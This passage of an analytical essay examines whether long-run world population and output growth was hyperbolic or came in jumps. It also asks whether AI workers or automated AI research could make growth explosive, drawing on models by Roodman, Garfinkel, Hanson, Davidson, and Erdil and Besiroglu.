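These tests are reassuring only to someone who already accepts the equation. Davidson points out that a model of this kind will predict eventual explosive growth if the growth rate rises on average over the data, whatever the shape of the rise. Growth is clearly faster now than in 5000 BCE, so no plausible correction to the ancient figures would remove the prediction.

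### Do the errors weaken the evidence for steady acceleration?

Here the errors matter much more. Davidson thinks they are large enough that the growth rate may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE. McEvedy and Jones estimate that the population rose from 5 million to 545 million over that period, an average growth rate of 0.07% a year. The middle column below applies HYDE's error ranges to their estimates, and the last column shows a population that grew at that average rate throughout.

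| Year | McEvedy and Jones, millions | Error range, millions | Constant growth, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 1–9 | 5 |
| 3000 BCE | 14 | 2–26 | 21 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 11–89 | 86 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 43–298 | 175 |
| 1000 CE | 265 | 144–386 | 356 |
| 1600 CE | 545 | 393–697 | 545 |

Constant growth stays within the range at every date in the table. Among the atlas's other dates, it falls outside the range only in 1400, soon after the Black Death, and by about 1%. But the ranges are so wide that steady acceleration, or a series of booms and collapses, would also fit within them.

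This is a problem for the hyperbola because, with Roodman's B of about 0.5 for population, the growth rate should have risen about tenfold over these years, as the population grew from 5 million to 545 million. The atlas does show a large rise, from 0.03% a year in the fifth millennium BCE to 0.25% in the sixteenth century. Biraben's estimates give 0.23% for the later period, so that figure is fairly secure, and any flat period may have ended before 1600. The earlier figure depends on population estimates of 5 million and 7 million that nobody can check.

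Roodman's two reruns do not test for this kind of error, because they move every figure in the same direction, by amounts that shrink smoothly towards the present. This tilts the whole curve without changing its shape much. Getting constant growth from the atlas would instead require raising the figure for 1000 BCE by about 70% and barely changing the one for 1 CE. The model also gives the most ancient observations a third of the weight of modern ones, which reduces the influence of bad figures but does not correct them.

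A better test would give each date its own random error, partly shared with neighbouring dates, and refit the model to thousands of the resulting histories. It would also try Biraben's population series in place of McEvedy and Jones's. The median date would probably not change much, for the reasons above. But the estimates of B would vary more, so the published standard error of 0.05 is probably too small.

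Even without ancient estimates, it is certain that population growth accelerated at some point. If a population grew by 0.07% a year, two people would have five million descendants in about 21,000 years. Humans have had language for at least 40,000 years, so their average growth rate before farming must have been much lower than 0.07%. Population figures quickly become more reliable after 1600, and they show growth rising until the 1960s. Growth therefore rose at least twice, once around the beginning of farming and again in the last few centuries. The population figures are compatible with Garfinkel's view that growth did not steadily accelerate in between.

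These problems affect Kremer's evidence from isolated regions less, because archaeologists can tell whether people had iron or boomerangs without knowing the population's size.

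## Did growth accelerate smoothly, or in a few jumps?

The ancient population estimates are consistent with a history in which the growth rate jumped when people began to farm, stayed roughly level for thousands of years, and jumped again around the Industrial Revolution. In that case, growth was never hyperbolic, and the steady growth since the 1960s is what normally follows a jump.

### Garfinkel's test of the hyperbola

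Every theory of the Industrial Revolution has to explain why growth is faster now than in 1500. Kremer's theory differs from the others by predicting that growth had been speeding up for thousands of years before then. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel therefore concentrated on the pre-industrial record. His main data were population figures of the kind Kremer had used, although he traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

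He fitted this equation:

growth rate of population = a·P^b

P is population, a sets the pace, and b is the same scale exponent as B. Garfinkel started with the oldest observations, then added later observations one at a time, re-estimating b after each addition.

| How Garfinkel ran the regression | Estimate of b |
|---|---|
| Every observation counts equally, data end in 1700 | roughly −0.2 to 0.5 |
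| Every observation counts equally, data run past about 1750 | above 0 |
| Longer intervals count for more | above 0 but below 1 for most end dates |
| The same, without the interval 10,000–5000 BCE | not clearly above 0 until about the Industrial Revolution |

Giving long intervals more weight is reasonable, since random ups and downs average out over them. But the result then depends on one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. In the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, population grew by only about a quarter in that time, far more slowly than in any later period of the same length. Growth clearly rose after that, but the theory of jumps also predicts a single rise at the start of farming.

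Leaving out the industrial era also matters because a single jump in the growth rate can produce a positive b. Suppose a population did not grow before 1700 and grew by 2% a year afterward. That growth is not hyperbolic, but the regression would still give a b well above zero, because growth was faster when the population was larger. So a positive b in data that include the last three centuries shows only that growth rose and stayed high. Kremer's values near 1 came from such data.

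Garfinkel also compared how well whole curves fitted the population figures. From 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, an exponential fitted better than a hyperbola with b set at 1. When he included the figure for 10,000 BCE, both fitted about equally badly.

Garfinkel turned to archaeology for evidence that did not depend on such guesses. Researchers can estimate how a region's population changed by counting how many of its radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and bones, come from each period. Most of these records show a short burst of growth, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming. In many of them, the population then stagnated or declined. During the millennia with bursts, these populations grew about as fast as the world is usually estimated to have grown between 1 and 1500 CE, so growth doesn't seem to have kept accelerating.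 Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that these data are useless for this question. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to him, trusted the data even less because people leave different remains when they change how they live.

### Was growth faster after 1 CE than before?

Christiano thought regressions on short-run growth rates were a poor test because those rates are so noisy. He preferred to compare two long periods. If population doubled between 1 and 1500 CE, the same growth rate would have produced a 100-fold increase over the previous ten thousand years. If population actually grew much less than that, growth must have accelerated well before industrialization.

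The answer depends on which population estimates one uses. McEvedy and Jones's figures imply growth of 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and 0.061% between 1 and 1500. Replacing their figures for 1 CE and 1500 with the United Nations' 300 million and 500 million gives 0.043% before 1 CE and 0.034% after, so growth slowed. Christiano accepted that errors of this size remove the evidence for acceleration in these centuries. He thought that the answer then depended mostly on prior beliefs, and that these favoured the smooth curve because it needs fewer constants.

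AI Impacts also argues for a smooth curve, using De Long's output series. Projecting forward the growth between 1 and 500 CE gives infinite output at some date between 1700 and 2000. The projected date is around 2100 using growth between 500 and 1000, and in the late twentieth century using growth between 1300 and 1950. If growth had been exponential, the projected dates would have kept getting later, which they did not. But the comparison adds little, because it relies on the same doubtful figures for the first millennium.

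### A slow step up

Garfinkel leans towards what he calls a phase transition, in which some barrier to growth fell or some new feedback began. The transition was slow. It started around 1500 and was mostly over in the leading economies by 1900, though the growth rate of total world output probably levelled off only around the middle of the twentieth century. On this reading, the change around 1960 was the end of the transition.

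The early part of the step may have owed little to invention. Garfinkel attributes much of the growth between 1500 and 1800 to wider trade and to crops from the Americas. Potatoes and maize, for example, allowed Chinese farmers to cultivate land that was unsuitable for rice or wheat. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, whose account Garfinkel describes, trade then raised wages in England. High wages gave people a reason to invent labour-saving machines, which cheap coal made profitable to run. Growth came to depend on invention instead of trade, and other countries copied England.

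Accounts like this explain why industry began in Britain, which the population theory does not explain well. Garfinkel estimates that China had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain and similar technology, but made negligible progress in the same period. More recently, South Korea grew perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea for long periods, and population size cannot explain the difference. Institutions alone can evidently keep growth far below its potential, so a similar barrier may once have held growth down everywhere.

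Defenders of the smooth trend can attribute Britain's lead to luck. Christiano estimated that Roodman's model, started from the year 1000, predicts the date of the Industrial Revolution with an error of 500 to 1,000 years in either direction. With that much uncertainty, a lead of a century or two for one region is unremarkable. This is a fair defence of the model, but it also means that the model is little help in explaining the Industrial Revolution, the event that most needs explaining.

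Garfinkel raises another objection, though he admits it stretches the theory unfairly. The theory implies that if ideas get even slightly harder to find as technology advances, a world of hunter-gatherers with today's population would soon grow faster than the modern economy. That is hard to believe, since they would have no writing, savings or laboratories. Roodman replies that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that a larger population tries out more of those too.

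### Roodman's reply and the end of the exchange

Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had tested for a b of 1, when any b above 0 produces a singularity. At Roodman's value of 0.55, the output of an economy growing at 3% a year would become infinite in about 60 years, compared with 33 if b were 1.

This objection is right, and Garfinkel's own interval of −0.2 to 0.5 supports it. The interval excludes Kremer's value but includes exponential growth and, at its upper edge, Roodman's estimate of about 0.5 for population. The pre-industrial data are too weak to distinguish exponential growth from Roodman's estimate.

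Roodman also complained that few people in this debate specify how the errors in their models behave. Without that, any gap between a curve and the data can be called noise, so the data can't count against the curve. For a proper test, a modeler has to state how large the gaps should be and whether one gap should predict the next.

Garfinkel conceded that b above 0 was the more important hypothesis and that moving between the two versions had made his essay confusing. He also proposed as a criterion that an estimate from good data for 5000 BCE to 1700 should not fall significantly below 0.5. But he said the regressions had hardly affected his views. He gave more weight to historians' accounts and to how different foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to be.

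Roodman also conceded that it was quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he put significant weight on all of them being in the past. But he thought this view lacked a simple theory, an equation in which the current state of the economy determines when the next episode comes.

By the end of the exchange, the two men disagreed less than they had seemed to at first. Garfinkel called the smooth and episodic histories of growth at least comparably plausible, and neither man thought the past ruled out another acceleration. Garfinkel thought that even on the episodic view, someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should think another jump more likely than not, though he did not say when it might come.

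### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson had already turned the idea of jumps into a formal model. Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy credits him with being the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long span. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, treated world product as a sum of economies that each grow exponentially:

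world product = foraging + farming + industry

Each term has a starting size and a constant growth rate. A faster-growing term can be too small to notice for a long time, but it eventually overtakes the others and largely determines how fast the total grows. The total's growth rate is therefore steady for long periods and rises when a faster-growing term becomes the largest.

Hanson took De Long's output series, changed the earliest figures, and fitted his models to it by least squares on the logarithms. A sum of three exponentials fitted visibly badly, because simply adding the terms makes the transition to industry too abrupt. A sum of four fitted well, but the extra term, which doubled every 58 years from about 1730, matched no obvious kind of economy.

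He then went back to three terms and combined them differently:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new economies. When a is 1, the formula is just their sum. Higher values of a give a more sudden switch, as when two ways of life compete for the same land. Values near 0 give a slow switch, as when the old and new economies help each other. The fitted value of a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry.

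| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's two versions had average errors of 1.7% and, for the four-term sum, 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because each version has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has two or three, so Hanson's versions should fit better. The data are also smoother than real history, since so many of the early figures are guesses.

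Hanson's series of exponential growth modes lies close to a smooth hyperbola, which is why the same rough data can support both. In his preferred version, world product doubled 8.9 times under foraging before growth sped up by a factor of 2^7.9, then another 7.6 times under farming before growth sped up by a factor of 2^7.2. Dividing the exponents of the speed-ups, 7.9 and 7.2, by the corresponding numbers of doublings gives a scale exponent of about 0.9.

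Whether farming was a separate mode is less certain than the table implies. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, estimated that prehistoric forager populations in Wyoming and Colorado grew by 0.041% a year over the long term, about the same rate as European farmers at the time (Archaeology, *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom*, 2015). At that rate a population doubles in about 1,700 years, over a hundred times faster than in Hanson's foraging mode. Forager populations cannot have grown that fast for two million years, so something other than farming must have sped up growth in these regions, perhaps the milder climate after the ice age.

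### Does the end of hyperbolic growth affect the modes?

In principle, the end of hyperbolic growth after 1960 does not undermine a forecast of another jump. Hanson's theory predicts steady growth once a mode dominates, and the farming mode lasted for thousands of years. On this theory, the decades since 1960 would be an ordinary stretch of the industrial mode.

The slowdown is a problem for Hanson's fitted versions, though not for the general idea, because they imply that growth should be faster by now. In the four-term sum, industry doubles every 15 years, which is growth of 4.7% a year. In the version he prefers, growth should have reached about 5.7% by 2020 and should still be rising. World output has grown by a little over 3% a year since 1973. De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year if spread evenly, accounts for less than half of the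 gap.

### What Hanson inferred about a fourth mode

Hanson assumed that the next change would resemble earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the past speed-ups gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He called this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate.

The result is much less precise than it appears. Three economic modes give only two speed-ups, and Hanson got a third by comparing foraging with the growth of animal brains over the past 550 million years. One of the two economic speed-ups depends on the growth rate of foragers, which he took from a couple of estimates of how many people lived hundreds of thousands of years ago. The result also changes with the model. The four-term sum gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years, while Hanson (1998), an earlier announcement in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range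 of one month to four years.

The timing of the next mode is even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. Hanson concluded only that a change within the next century was likely if faster modes are possible. He tested the method by fitting it to data that ended in 1900. The four-term sum predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his data, but his preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth.

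Hanson suggests that jumps would recur because each new mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. This would explain why the economy doubled a similar number of times between jumps. But it does not show that a fourth mode exists. Although every earlier mode gave way to a faster one, the current mode might not.

### Industrialisation as a change of technique

Economists have built a dozen or so models in which an economy moves from one way of producing to another. One of the simplest, in Hansen and Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (2002), has a single good and two ways to make it. The "Malthus" technique uses land, labour and capital, while the "Solow" technique uses only labour and capital.

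At first only the Malthus technique is profitable. Productivity improves, but population growth keeps people poor, as in Kremer's model. Eventually productivity improves enough to make the Solow technique profitable too. Population growth then holds income back less, because production depends less on land. Living standards rise, and in the long run the economy behaves like a standard model of steady growth.

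Hansen and Prescott stress that the structure of their economy never changes. Both techniques are available from the start, and the move from one to the other is inevitable as long as productivity keeps improving. Living standards can therefore shift sharply even though the underlying rules stay the same. The model takes productivity growth as given, so the shift also doesn't require research to speed up as population grows.

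A break in growth is hard to locate using statistics on world output. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, dates the take-off to about 1700 by finding the level of output above which the historical figures best follow a power law. But the yearly values of a smooth hyperbola follow a power law from the beginning, so finding a power law is not evidence of a break.

### Nielsen's claim that there was no take-off

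Ron Nielsen, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, by contrast denies that industrialization changed the course of growth at all. He plots one divided by the size of the population or economy against time. If growth is hyperbolic with a B of 1, these values fall along a straight line. A straight line has no point where the trend changes, so in his view the apparent take-off is an illusion created by the hyperbola's shape.

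*Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen 2015) finds three such lines, with gaps between them. For each line, Nielsen's constants imply a date at which the population would have reached infinity.

| Period | Growth rate, start to end | Date of infinite population |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–500 BCE | 0.010% to 0.252% | about 100 BCE |
| 500–1200 CE | 0.066% to 0.123% | 2013 |
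| 1400–1950 | 0.157% to 1.142% | 2037 |

Nielsen's *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) applies the method to Maddison's output figures. One line fits world output from 1000 to 1955 and implies infinite output in 1972, but from about 1955 output grows more slowly than the line predicts.

Nielsen is right that the familiar graph of world output, flat for centuries and then nearly vertical, is not evidence of a jump. However, his own method hides jumps, because he plots one divided by output, which squeezes the modern era into a sliver at the bottom of the graph. His curve puts output in 1913 at about $2.0 trillion, while Maddison's figure is $2.7 trillion. On Nielsen's graph, that gap is less than 1% of the line's height in the year 1. Output grew by about 2.1% a year between 1870 and 1913, compared with 1.3% on his curve. Growth in this period was also faster than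 Roodman's model predicted, even though that model allows for random shocks.

Nielsen also starts a new line whenever the old one stops fitting the data. He uses three for world population and two for African output, where the second line starts in about 1820 and is 4.2 times as steep as the first. He has world output figures for only two dates before 1500, and the figure for the year 1 is 77% above his curve. With so few data points and so much freedom to add lines, straight lines are weak evidence of a single law. A straight line for total output is also compatible with a take-off in living standards, because output can stay on one curve while the source of its growth shifts from population growth to rising income per person.

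If we accept his fits, the modern break has a precedent. Growth stopped following the first hyperbola about four centuries before that curve would have reached infinity. It dropped to about a quarter of its earlier rate, and when hyperbolic growth resumed, the new curve reached infinity some 2,100 years later than the first would have. Hyperbolic growth could therefore resume after the modern break without returning to the old curve.

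### What each picture implies about another acceleration

| Picture of the past | Meaning of the steady growth since the 1960s | What could speed growth up again |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth acceleration through the ideas feedback loop | a link in the loop has broken | repairing the link |
| One slow step (Garfinkel) | the step is complete | a new cause, which the past does not identify |
| A series of modes (Hanson) | a mode is running its normal course | a faster-growing sector that overtakes the rest |
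| A change of technique (Hansen and Prescott) | production has largely escaped its dependence on land | a technique that removes another scarce input |
| Hyperbolas with breaks (Nielsen) | the latest of three breaks | unknown |

The argument that AI could restore a lost feedback loop applies only if growth accelerated smoothly. If growth rose in a single step, AI could still raise it again, but the evidence would have to come from what AI can do, because there would be no earlier loop of the same kind. The same is true of Hansen and Prescott's model. An AI system that replaced workers would remove labour as a scarce input, much as the Solow technique removed land, but the model doesn't imply that such a technique will arrive.

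Hanson's growth modes imply a sharper acceleration than Roodman's hyperbola, with less warning, so rejecting the hyperbola does not necessarily imply a calmer future. In one of Hanson's illustrations, a new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its value in 2040 and by 6% of its value in 2041, so that growth of 3% would become about 3.2%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Someone watching only total output would see steady growth almost until the jump, so sixty years of steady growth are hardly evidence against one. They are not evidence for one either, and Hanson's theory gives forecasters little help with dates because it fits a jump next decade as well as a jump in two centuries.

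## Would AI labour restore the feedback from output to research?

If the ideas feedback loop did drive the long acceleration, restoring it might bring the acceleration back. Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop. Since about 1880, higher output has made people richer instead of more numerous. But if AI systems could do people's work, higher output could pay for more AI systems, and some of those could do research.

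Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any job a person can do, at lower cost. Total labour would then be human labour plus robot labour. Higher output would still not bring more people, but it would pay for more robots, so labour would again be an accumulable input. Growth sped up the last time labour was accumulable, and by default Davidson expects it to do so again.

That is an argument by analogy, and robots differ from people in ways that might matter. One way to check the argument is to adapt the equations for farming societies, which need only small changes to describe an economy of machines.

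### The same condition with machines in place of people

Let Z be the stock of all capital, counting AI workers along with ordinary machines and buildings. Output is:

Y = A·Z^(1−θ)

A is technology, and θ is the weight in production of land and other inputs that nobody can increase. Human labour does not appear, because AI systems do all the work. The economy reinvests a fixed share of output, s, and uses a fixed share of its capital for research:

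dZ/dt = s·Y

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·Z^λ

As before, λ measures how much extra research effort adds to the flow of ideas, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the last two equations by Z and A gives the two growth rates:

growth rate of capital = s·A/Z^θ

growth rate of technology = Z^λ/A^β

A 1% rise in technology raises capital's growth rate by 1%, while a 1% rise in capital lowers it by θ%. Capital growth therefore speeds up if technology is growing at more than θ times the rate of capital. Similarly, technology growth speeds up if technology is growing at less than λ/β times the rate of capital. Both speed up if:

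θ < (growth rate of technology)/(growth rate of capital) < λ/β

The ratio can lie between these limits only if λ/β is greater than θ. In that case, the economy moves into this range from any starting point. For example, if technology is growing too slowly, capital growth falls and technology growth rises until the ratio is within the limits. The ratio then stays within them and growth keeps accelerating. If λ/β is less than θ, the same reasoning implies that growth keeps slowing down.

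This is the same condition as for accelerating growth in a farming society. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the estimate for US research, λ/β is about 0.32. The loop works comfortably if θ is 0.1 and just fails if θ is one-third, Kremer's generous figure for farming. Land matters much less now. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put natural resources' share of income below 5%, with no appreciable rise. At 5%, ideas could get harder to find about six times as fast as they seem to now before the loop failed. But the share might rise if the economy became hundreds of times larger with the same supply of land.

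In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition in terms of the inputs an economy can accumulate. For growth to accelerate, a 1% increase in all these inputs has to raise output by more than about 0.68% (1 minus 0.32). Output would rise by the full 1% if the economy could copy every factory, worker and piece of land. Erdil and Besiroglu think the evidence puts the actual rise well above 0.68%, so growth would accelerate for at least some time after full automation.

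The derivation makes strong assumptions. AI systems replace people in every production and research task, output can always buy more AI workers at the same price, and their owners keep reinvesting the same share of output. AI researchers also face the same λ and β as human ones. The ratio λ/β is fairly well established for people, because it is roughly productivity growth divided by the growth of research effort. It could be lower for AI if thousands of copies of one system tend to have the same ideas and so duplicate more of one another's work. Halving λ while β stayed the same would lower the threshold for θ from 0.32 to 0.16, which is still well above 5%.

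### How fast would growth accelerate?

Meeting the condition means that growth will keep rising, but it could rise slowly. In the model with people, the scale exponent B is λ − βθ. With AI workers, the long-run value of B for output works out as:

B = (λ − βθ)/(1 + β + λ − βθ)

| Fixed-factor share (θ) | B with people | B with AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
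| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| one-third | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The two columns always have the same sign, but the feedback is much weaker with AI workers than with people. If θ is 0.1, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 60% with people and only about 10% with AI workers. Population in the simple farming model adjusts to new technology at once, whereas AI workers have to be built from saved output, and their numbers can grow faster only if technology improves.

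At a B of 0.14, an economy already on this path and growing at 3% a year would need about 200 years to reach 30%. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as the US figures suggest, the restored feedback therefore cannot produce explosive growth within a few decades by itself. For that to happen, either growth would have to jump first for some other reason, or research in some important fields would have to face much milder diminishing returns.

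A jump is quite possible, because cheap AI workers would raise growth even without any new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a model in which technology stands still. Output depends on labour, with a weight of 0.7, and on ordinary capital, with a weight of 0.3. Saved output buys more of both. Growth is then constant, and it is proportional to:

s/c^0.7

Here s is the share of output saved and c is the cost of an AI system that does as much work as one person. With US figures for capital and labour, growth passes 30% a year if c is $15,000 and s is 20%, about what Western countries have saved in the past.

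The $15,000 comes from a comparison with the brain. A best guess in the literature is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. When Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, a dollar spent on AI chips and their electricity bought about 2 × 10^18 calculations a year. Dividing the first annual figure by the second gives $15,000, assuming that AI software could use its calculations as well as the brain does. A higher estimate for the brain, 10^16 calculations a second, raises the cost to $150,000. Growth would then be about 6% a year, double the present rate but far from explosive. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu expect, the cost would fall to $15,000 in about eight years.

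This calculation leaves out some costs. AI would need robots to do many jobs, and an industrial robot for welding cars costs around $100,000. A rush to buy chips would also raise their price. If AI systems and other capital wore out at 30% a year, the economy would have to save 40% of output instead of 20%, a rate some East Asian countries have reached. But better software could make an AI worker much cheaper than the comparison with the brain implies.

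Suppose AI workers arrive when technology is growing at 1% a year, and are cheap enough for the capital stock, which includes them, to grow at 30%. In the model with research, if θ is 0.1 and β is 3.1, output growth stays just under 30% for about five years. It reaches 35% after ten years and 46% after fifteen, when the economy is nearly 150 times its original size. If technology kept growing at 1% instead, output growth would sink towards 10%, so for the first decade the feedback mainly keeps the jump in growth from fading.

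### Hanson's machine workers

The distinction between a jump and a feedback also helps in reading an early model of this kind. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) announced that machines able to replace workers could easily raise steady growth tenfold or more. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents the full version, which starts from a standard growth model and lets computers either help human workers or replace them. While computers are expensive, they do few jobs, and wages rise with output. Once they become cheap enough, it is profitable to build machines that replace people.

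Hanson gave human labour a weight of 0.25 in production, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years. In his model, output grows at 4.3% a year without machine workers, doubling every 16 years, and at 45% a year with them, doubling every 18 months. If people keep a few jobs with a combined weight of 0.05, the doubling time rises to 27 months.

About nine-tenths of the 45% comes from falling computer prices, which Hanson took as given. If prices stopped falling, the same formula with machine workers would give growth of 4.3%, no faster than before. The model is therefore little evidence of whether a feedback would return. It shows that if the price of labour starts to fall as fast as the price of computing, growth will be extremely fast for as long as prices keep falling.

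In a variation, technology improves and computers get cheaper as firms gain experience of production, which does create a feedback. Hanson chose constants that reproduce the 16-year doubling time. Lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, and raising that of computers to match, cuts the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24, growth accelerates without limit. It is hard to believe that automating one twenty-fifth of human work would do this, so the constants probably put the economy very close to the threshold for explosive growth before machines replace any workers. Hanson also preferred to rely on the version with steady growth because it was more conservative.

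### Automating production, research or both

Davidson's hypothetical robots do every job, but AI might learn to do research long before it can build houses, or the other way round. Trammell and Korinek's survey treats these cases separately. The table below applies the equations above to each case, assuming a constant human workforce.

| Work that AI takes over | Condition for accelerating growth | Result if θ is 0.1, λ is 1 and β is 3.1 |
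|---|---|---|
| Production only | technology growth must itself keep rising | steady growth of 10% a year if technology grows at 1% |
| Research only | λ/β above 1 | a temporary rise, then slower growth |
| Production and research | λ/β above θ | accelerating growth |

Automating production has a large effect because machines can then build more machines. In the simplest case, where land isn't scarce, the number of machines each machine can build in a year sets the growth rate. If technology also improves, growth accelerates even if nobody automates research. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

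Land turns this acceleration into steady growth, but the steady rate can be very high. It equals the growth rate of technology divided by the combined weight of the inputs that do not grow with output. Those inputs now include human labour, so their weight is about two-thirds and output per person grows about one and a half times as fast as technology. If only land remained, with a weight of 5%, output would grow twenty times as fast as technology. Output would then grow by 20% a year if technology grew by 1%, without any feedback from output to ideas.

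Trammell and Korinek add that full automation of production does not require AI workers to keep getting cheaper. If machines that can do all work can be built at some cost, however high, ordinary economic growth will raise wages until the machines are worth building. This makes a change of regime likely eventually, though it could be very far off.

Automating research alone is less promising. If the number of people still limits output, extra machines raise output only by finding ideas, and land's small weight in production no longer helps. Each doubling of technology doubles output, which pays for twice as many AI researchers. With β at 3.1, however, keeping technology growing at the same rate would take nearly nine times as many. Growth would rise while AI was taking over research and then fade. Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth might accelerate if very many AI researchers could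 work in parallel without getting in one another's way, but might otherwise stay within bounds.

Davidson still expects automated research to lead to explosive growth, mainly because working out how to automate a job is a kind of research. AI systems that could do all research would presumably soon find ways to automate production. This is plausible for office work, which needs little besides software. It is less certain for jobs that need robots, where many of the obstacles are in manufacturing, testing and safety.

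Growth can accelerate in these models without full automation. Davidson also considers a version in which people and machines share the work in both production and research. Capital now earns about 40% of income. If its share rose to about 75% in both activities, the feedback from output to capital and ideas would be strong enough for growth to accelerate. This result depends on the form of the model. In versions where people and machines complement each other more closely, no amount of capital is enough until machines can properly replace people.

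### Loops inside AI research

These calculations all use a single β for technology as a whole, but estimates of β vary widely between fields and are lowest in the fields that would matter most here. Besides the 0.2 for computer chips, Davidson cites a value equivalent to 0.15 for machine-learning software. If λ is 1, λ/β is 5 for chips and almost 7 for software, so both pass even the strict test for automating research alone.

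This makes a much narrower loop possible. Better AI software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. No one has to build a factory or sell anything, so each round could take only months. A somewhat wider loop includes chip design, but factories have to make the improved chips before those chips can speed up research. The loop through the whole economy is wider still. Higher output pays for more chips, power stations and robots, but this loop can run on its own only if AI can do most kinds of work.

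The narrow loop also has limits. Training a new AI system takes months, and AI systems doing research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Having a thousand times as many researchers would help less if they had to share the same chips. The published values of β also come from periods when spending on chips was rising quickly, which may have made software progress look easier than it would be with a fixed supply.

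*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the narrow and wide loops. It models research as a network of sectors, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. As in the semi-endogenous model, ideas get harder to find in each sector. Automation strengthens two kinds of feedback. One is technological and runs between research sectors, as when better software speeds up chip design. The other is economic, since higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, which in the paper means superexponential, if these feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns.

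An example with invented numbers shows why the combination matters. Suppose each 1% improvement in AI software makes AI researchers productive enough to achieve a further 0.8%, after accounting for diminishing returns. That 0.8% leads to another 0.64%, and so on, until the loop dies out with a total improvement of 5%, five times the original.

Suppose that each 1% improvement in software also leads to a 0.5% improvement in chips, partly through better design and partly because higher output pays for more chip research. Suppose too that each 1% improvement in chips leads to a 0.5% improvement in software. The 5% gain in software then improves chips by 2.5%, which improves software by 1.25%. The software loop multiplies that by five, to 6.25%. Because 6.25% is more than the 5% that began the round, each round is bigger than the last and growth accelerates. The software loop would have died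 out on its own, and so would the feedback between software and chips if AI had not automated software research.

This changes the answer on partial automation. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. By comparison, an economy with a β of 3.1 would need 200 years to go from 3% growth to 30%. The difference probably comes mostly from software, where ideas have been getting harder to find much more slowly than in the rest of the economy. Software can therefore supply most of the feedback, and other sectors have to contribute very little.

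Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough, which is a big assumption. The simulation also starts from full automation of software research, so it does not estimate when that will happen. The result is only as reliable as the measured trends in software, which cover a far shorter period than the US research data and come from a field where investment was growing rapidly.

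A feedback loop inside AI research is also less like the historical feedback, which ran from ideas to output to people. The software loop bypasses output at first, so the long record of population and output doesn't show whether it can run, and the end of hyperbolic growth is hardly evidence against it. The economic feedback in the network model does resemble the historical one.

### How far does the analogy with people hold?

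AI workers could multiply much faster than people. A child takes around twenty years to become an adult worker, and each one has to learn everything from scratch. A company can copy a trained AI system onto any suitable chip, and it can choose its best system to copy. In Kremer's fuller model, the old feedback loop ended because technology grew faster than population. This would be much less likely to happen again if the labour force could double every two or three years.

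Copies need hardware, though. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the US labour force of 165 million. A useful AI workforce would therefore require more chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. Erdil and Besiroglu modelled this delay by spreading the effect of each year's investment over several later years, and found that it reduced growth only a little. They concluded that investment delays would prevent explosive growth only if the stock of capital adjusted much more slowly than the rest of the economy grew.

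The nearest precedent that Erdil and Besiroglu give for a capital stock growing by 30% a year is China, whose economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. They think doubling that best rate is plausible if AI helps to do the building. But China was copying technology that already existed elsewhere, and it could buy advanced machines from other countries. An economy at the frontier would have no one to buy from, and would have to work out for itself how to expand its most complicated industries many times over.

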